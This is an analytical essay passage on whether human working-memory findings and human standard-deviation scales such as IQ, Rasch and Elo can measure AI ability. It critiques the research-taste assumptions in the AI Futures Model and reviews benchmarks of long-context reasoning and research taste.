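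Newer models still have trouble with harder tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) covers GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did quite well, but they all did much worse as the tasks got harder. *General Decision Models* (2026), from October, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lose accuracy on texts longer than 16,000 tokens and make least use of evidence near the middle. None of these studies covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

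Adding more storage does not reliably fix the problem. *AgentLongBench* also reports tests of an open model, Qwen3-30B, with external memory systems that save information and retrieve it later. At most lengths, the model did better without them.

### Whether the same abilities go together

Working memory correlates with reasoning ability across people, so one might look for a similar correlation across models. Anyone who forecasts from human correlations assumes that abilities correlated in people are also correlated in machines.

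Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, collected the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. Their main analysis compares the rankings of 52 models with fewer than ten billion weights across the benchmarks. Two mathematics benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.855. But of three benchmarks meant to test common-sense reasoning, one had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.06 with the other two. Performance on one summarising test was also a poor predictor of performance on another.

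With 52 models, an observed correlation of 0.06 could come from a true correlation as high as 0.34, but one near 0.855 is very unlikely. Whether people would show a different pattern is less certain, because Zan and colleagues assumed that the human abilities are related and did not test people on the benchmarks. They deliberately excluded larger models so that size would not dominate the rankings. Including them would probably raise the correlations, just as differences in age raise the correlation between height and vocabulary among schoolchildren.

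All nine models that Wang and colleagues tested got a perfect score on digit span, so digit span cannot show any correlation with reasoning across them. Llama 3 8B and GPT-5.4 can both repeat 20 digits, but GPT-5.4 is far better at reasoning, so the ability to reproduce a list doesn't explain the difference.

Working memory scores do correlate with broader ability on tests where models' scores vary more. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* reports that n-back performance correlated closely with general capability across models. Hou and colleagues compared their tracking scores with a public ranking of how well models use software tools and found a rank correlation of 0.45, but simple arithmetic correlated with the same ranking at 0.72. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that tracking matters more than any other skill that better models tend to have.

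### Two readings

These findings may mean that storage was never what limited reasoning. Language models can store a vast amount, yet they fail when they have to ignore an outdated value, apply a change or combine facts, as the attention-control account of human reasoning would predict. A model that keeps reporting an old blood-pressure reading resembles a person who keeps trying a rule that has already failed.

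The other reading is that the window is a different parameter from working memory, so its size can't be used to test claims about working memory. A person could also repeat 50 digits by reading them from a transcript, but this wouldn't show that their working memory had grown. The experiments fit this reading well. Models reached their limits on texts that filled a small part of the window, and many failed to retain even one number that wasn't written down. If their working memory is whatever holds intermediate results during a calculation, it may be smaller than a person's or only a few times larger.

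The effect of written steps is the best evidence against the first reading. Accuracy on the running totals rose from 31.7% to 88.0% when models could write down intermediate results, which is hard to explain if having somewhere to keep them made no difference. However, a model passes through all its layers again for every token it writes, so the gain could come from either the storage or the extra processing.

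The second reading is therefore better supported for the context window, and it undermines the calculation at the start. This doesn't mean that a larger working memory would improve a model's reasoning. Even if the window is the wrong parameter, attention control could still be the bottleneck.

### An experiment to separate them

To find out, researchers would have to enlarge a model's internal workspace without changing its context window. In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) describe a method that could be adapted for this. After each question they add several *memory blocks*, short runs of special tokens with no meaning of their own. They first train the model to predict each step of a worked solution from the blocks without seeing the earlier steps, so that it learns to keep intermediate results there. They then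 train it to give the final answer after each block. They report that, on school mathematics problems, the method does at least as well as earlier ways of reasoning without written steps.

Simply adding blocks would also add processing, which is the same ambiguity as with written steps. A better design would give every model the same number of blocks, say 32, and restrict how many earlier blocks each later step can read. The amount of processing would stay about the same while the storage changed. The researchers would also have to hide the question once the first blocks had processed it, or the model could reread it and would not need to hold anything. The two readings then make different predictions:

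| Change | If storage does not limit reasoning | If it does, and the window is a different parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Longer window, same workspace | No gain | No gain |
| Larger workspace, same window | No gain | Gain on problems that require holding more values |

The problems would need to cover a wide range of loads because extra capacity would make little difference on problems that were much too easy or too hard, as in Frischkorn and Oberauer's simulations. Training another group of models to drop outdated values, with the workspace unchanged, would also help. If this training improved reasoning and a larger workspace didn't, attention control would be the more likely bottleneck.

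Researchers would have to train many copies of a model from different random starting points, as Zhao and colleagues did. They could then measure how much reasoning improves each time the workspace doubles, which nobody has managed to do with people. The resulting curve would describe models of one design, and human brains might follow a different curve.

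## Human standard deviations as a unit for superhuman ability

Forecasts about superhuman minds often express ability in human standard deviations (SDs). Reasoning ability can't be counted the way squares held in memory can, so the meaning of ten SDs depends on how psychologists built the scale.

### How IQ is built

An IQ score is a rank in disguise. A test's publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks the people in each age group by their number of correct answers, and gives each rank the score it would have on a normal curve with an average of 100 and an SD of 15:

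| Share of people who do worse | SDs above average | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | 1 | 115 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 130 |
| 99.87% | 3 | 145 |
| 99.997% | 4 | 160 |

IQ scores follow a bell curve because test publishers scale them to fit one. Someone who moves from 100 to 115 passes 34% of the population, while someone who moves from 130 to 145 passes about 2%. Both steps are one standard deviation by definition, but nobody has shown that they are equal increases in ability.

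The number of people tested also limits how high the scale goes. In a sample of 2,000, the best performer gets an IQ of about 152. If everyone alive took the test, the top score would be about 195. A mind that did better than all eight billion would score above 195, but its rank would not indicate whether it was slightly or enormously better. Scores such as the IQ of 1,000 in forecasts about gene editing are therefore genetic predictions that do not correspond to any known level of performance.

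Any relabelling that keeps people in the same order is equally faithful to the ranks, and it can turn a straight relation into a curved one. Suppose four people solve 10, 20, 30 and 40 problems an hour, and two psychologists label their ability differently:

| Problems solved | Label on scale A | Label on scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 4 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 |

On scale A, each point of ability is worth ten more problems an hour. On scale B, a point is worth ten problems at the bottom and 2.5 at the top, which looks like diminishing returns. Suppose someone forecasts a machine with ten times the ability of the best person. On scale A that is 40 points, and extending the straight line gives 400 problems an hour. On scale B it is 80 points, and extending the curve gives 73. The studies that found a nearly straight relation between test scores and later success have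 the same limitation, because the shape of that relation depends partly on how the scores are scaled.

### Scales that reach further

Item-difficulty models put people and problems on one scale. The Rasch model is the simplest version of the formula that Frischkorn and Oberauer used to simulate matrix problems, with θ for ability and b for difficulty but no allowance for guessing:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

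One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, at any point on the scale. The scale can also extend past the best person. If a machine solves 88% of problems with a difficulty of 5, which some people can also solve, its ability is about 7. If it also solves half of a set of new problems that no person can solve, those problems have a difficulty of about 7, and researchers can use them to measure a stronger machine.

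This unit works only if problems have the same order of difficulty for every mind. The language models in the previous section repeated 50 digits almost perfectly but did no better than guessing when they had to respond to the middle letter of a string. People find the letter task easy and the digit task impossible, so no single set of difficulties fits both groups. More than one scale also fits the same answers. Replacing ability θ with e^θ and difficulty b with e^b gives the probability of a correct answer as ability ÷ (ability + difficulty), which fits every answer equally well. Each extra point on the old scale multiplies the score on the new one by about 2.7.

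Chess ratings use a similar formula with opponents in place of problems. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882, and the best programs are rated around 3,600. Taken at face value, that gap means Carlsen would score 1.6 points in 100 games against them. But the programs' ratings come mostly from games against one another, so the two numbers come from different pools of players. Ratings also can't describe three programs if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Finally, perfect play limits how strong a player can be, and near that limit most games are draws, so large improvements in calculation barely change the rating.

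METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in human working time. A system's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Minutes are a natural unit, but a system that did better than people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. If such a system ever arrives, the trend in time horizons must bend upwards at some point, and nobody knows where. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, discusses this problem in the AI Futures Model, a December 2025 forecast by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The parameter that sets how sharply the trend bends could move that model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

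The forecasters have since added a measure that they prefer. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2 today and expects coding to be fully automated when it reaches about 20. He estimates that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, it would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19.

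Even forecasts of uplift depend on a choice of scale. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that pace, uplift would take about eight months to go from 2 to 20 if its excess over 1 grows exponentially, and about 14 months if uplift itself does. Kokotajlo thinks the surveys exaggerate the pace. The difference between the two forecasts is tolerable because 20 is only ten times the current value, and because researchers can keep measuring uplift along the way.

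### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model relies on human SDs to forecast what happens after AI automates coding. Progress then depends increasingly on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a company whose taste doubles gets twice as much research from the same experiments.

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, originally set the median researcher's taste at 1 and the 99.9th percentile's at 3.7. On a normal curve, the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 SDs above the median. The model treats taste as exponential in SDs, so each SD multiplies it by 3.7^(1/3.09), or 1.53, until it approaches a ceiling. The table compares this, without the ceiling, with a straight line through the same two points:

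| SDs above the median researcher | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 3.09 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 13 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 45 | 8.9 |

One critic asked whether someone nine SDs above the median could really find research ideas 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times better, and answered that he had no idea. (He rounded 3.09 to 3, which is why his figure is higher than the table's.)

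Nine SDs is close to the level of the model's first superintelligent researcher, an AI defined as exceeding the top human researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one. The AI's taste under this definition depends heavily on the unit used to measure the gaps. The model uses SDs. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.09 SDs above the median, the AI is three times as far above the median, at 9.3 SDs, and its taste is 3.7³, or 51. If the gaps were measured in taste instead, the top researcher's 3.7 would be 2.7 above the median's 1, and the AI's taste would be 3.7 + 5.4, or 9.1.

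The forecasters define general superintelligence in the same way, as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. That gap depends on how many people are in the comparison. The best of a thousand people is typically about three SDs above the median, and the best of a million nearly five. With the same gain per SD, using the best of a million would raise the superintelligent researcher's taste from 51 to about 420. The forecasters noticed this problem in their general definition and specified a population, imagining that everyone who took the SAT had trained professionally for the task. This makes the definition consistent, but another population would have been just as reasonable and would have required a different level of ability.

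### What follows if taste is not exponential

The model assumes that an AI gains a fixed number of SDs of taste each time its *effective compute* doubles. Effective compute is the computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable system. Because taste is exponential in SDs, each doubling multiplies taste by a fixed factor. Better taste speeds up research, which raises effective compute and improves taste again.

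This loop accelerates by itself if taste doubles often enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. With Lifland's original median settings, each doubling of effective compute brought 0.248 doublings of taste, a gain of 19%, but acceleration required 0.315. Each round of improvement would therefore take about 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. Allowing for uncertainty about the settings, 38% of the simulations accelerated.

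On the straight line, the same SDs would improve taste much less. Doubling effective compute would raise taste by about 10% for an AI that matches the top human researcher, and by about 4% for one at nine SDs. In far more than half of the simulations, a loop driven by taste alone would then slow down well before reaching the superintelligent researcher. Whether AI progress explodes can thus depend on whether a very good researcher is better described as "3.7 times the median" or "three SDs above it".

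The forecasters replied to the critic that the ceiling makes growth slower than exponential in practice, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They cited their own survey of 12 people, though they warned against relying on it. The survey compared the gain in taste per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per SD from the median to the top. Exponential growth would make the two gains equal, giving a ratio of 1. The median answer was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. Linear growth would have given a ratio between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how they calculated it.

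The survey is mild evidence for an exponential among people, though it measured opinions about researchers rather than their output. It does not bear on the critic's question about nine SDs. The ceiling is relevant to that question only if its assumed height is roughly right, and no human data can establish that.

Another commenter doubted that taste is a general capacity. He described it as a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments and that become less useful as a field changes. If so, a mind with nine SDs of taste would have to keep running experiments to maintain it.

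In August 2026, Lifland raised the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI systems gain SDs from 2.1 to 2.3. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* attributes the changes to an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research that suggested faster progress in taste. Because the definition of the superintelligent researcher's taste cubes the top researcher's, the 8% increase from 3.7 to 4 raises it by 26%, from 51 to 64. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, uses 4.35, which gives 82. With Lifland's two new settings and nothing else changed, a doubling of effective compute would produce about 0.29 doublings of taste, still just below the 0.315 needed for acceleration. The forecasters also began to account for the time needed to retrain a model with each new method, which makes very fast progress less likely.

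Forecasts of when AI will automate research depend much less on these extrapolations. METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters instead of 33 and leaves out taste, still gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. But Kwa does not use his model to forecast what happens after that, and he notes that superhuman taste could make progress faster than it predicts.

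### Tests of research taste

If researchers could measure taste in current AI systems, they could check at least the human part of the scale. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were within the range expected from guessing.

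With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, and got only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The researchers' disagreements make it hard to measure taste in SDs. When comparing proposals written for the same question, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. Saying that someone is three SDs above the median in taste requires ranking people by taste, and at that level of agreement even the right answers are unclear. The test also cannot measure superhuman taste, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them and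 was right.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test without that limit. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, won 64%. If these were chess games, a 64% score would mean a lead of about 100 rating points. But the test only used moments when the person had gone wrong, and Anthropic warns that it is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgement. To convert the result into SDs, we would need many people of known rank to face the same 129 choices.

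The tests also give conflicting results for the same model. According to Halstead, P-Zero's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on research tasks whose outcomes can be checked. On TASTE, Opus 5 did about as well as guessing. Both results could be right if choosing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, but then a single number of SDs can't describe a model's "research taste".

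### How wide the human range is

Forecasting in SDs also requires knowing how much people differ in ability compared with the gap between people and other minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues that the human range is narrow. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, because their brains have nearly the same design. If he is right, an AI that matched the least able person would overtake the most able one soon after.

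Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that the range of human ability is wide when measured by what people can do. A beginner at chess almost never beats a grandmaster, and chess programs took decades to go from one level to the other. Mac Hack won a tournament game against an amateur in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If human ability occupied a tiny part of the scale, programs should have crossed it quickly.

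Some recent crossings have been much faster. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. AI went from below a skilled person to far above one on this task in less than a year, though this doesn't show how far the worst programmer is from the best. The time a crossing takes is an imperfect measure of that distance, because it also depends on how fast money and computing power are growing.

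Grace explains the wide range by suggesting that people carry different harmful mutations. Wheelbarrows built to the same plan can range from useless to excellent if some are missing a part, though they differ very little. Human brains could likewise share one design but perform very differently because each has different small faults. If so, human brains would be close together in design, as Yudkowsky says, but he would be wrong to infer from this that human abilities are also close together.

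If Grace is right, human SDs measure freedom from faults, which has a maximum. Suppose people have 100 small faults each on average, and the number varies by chance with an SD of 10. Someone with no faults would be ten SDs above average, the most that removing faults could achieve. Going further would require improving the design itself, and human variation includes no examples of that. However, it is uncertain how much of the variation comes from faults. Some genetic differences may instead be trade-offs, in which each version of a gene is better for something.

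### Whether every mind has a place on one line

All of these scales assume that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds can't be ranked this way. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and note that there are very many kinds of both. Combining a mind's performance across all of them into one number requires deciding which kinds to count separately and how much weight to give each, and they see no way to do this that isn't arbitrary.

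Suppose mind A scores 10 at mathematics and 2 at reading social situations, while mind B scores 5 at both. If the two skills count equally, A averages 6 and B averages 5. If social skill counts three times as much as mathematics, A's average drops to 4 and B's stays at 5. These weightings are equally plausible but rank the minds in opposite orders, so there is no answer to which mind is more intelligent or how many SDs separate them.

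Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with failures few people would make. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, one such mistake would prove that the system is far below us. They compare the mistake to a human optical illusion, which reveals a blind spot but is little evidence about overall intelligence. They also would not infer broad ability from a machine's high IQ score, because a machine can do well on IQ tests without the wider abilities that the tests may predict in people. They object to graphs of exploding intelligence as well, because if minds can't be ranked in a single order, there is no quantity to plot.

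One reply is that abilities are strongly correlated. If so, most reasonable weights rank minds in nearly the same order, and a single number predicts a good deal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a real general factor would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that there is one. The evidence supports their doubt more for machines than for people. Among the Irish schoolchildren described earlier, a single component accounted for roughly 40% of the variance in test scores, which is useful but leaves most of the variance unexplained. Among the 52 small language models in the previous section, two tests of common-sense reasoning correlated at only 0.06.

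A better reply doesn't need the general factor. Even if A and B have different strengths and can't be ranked against each other, a mind C that scores 12 at mathematics and 11 at social situations is ahead of both whatever the weights, as long as both skills count for something. People usually define superintelligence this way, as a system that does better than humans at virtually every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems are more likely to keep some weaknesses than to become superintelligent in this sense, but their prediction doesn't count against the definition.

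The reply allows some minds to be ranked but doesn't define the distances between them. C leads B by seven points in mathematics and six in social situations, but those numbers depend on how each test is scored. The AI Futures Model's definition of superintelligence avoids weighting one task against another because it sets a separate requirement for virtually every task. But each requirement is a lead of twice the human gap, so each task needs a unit that is still meaningful above the level of the best person.
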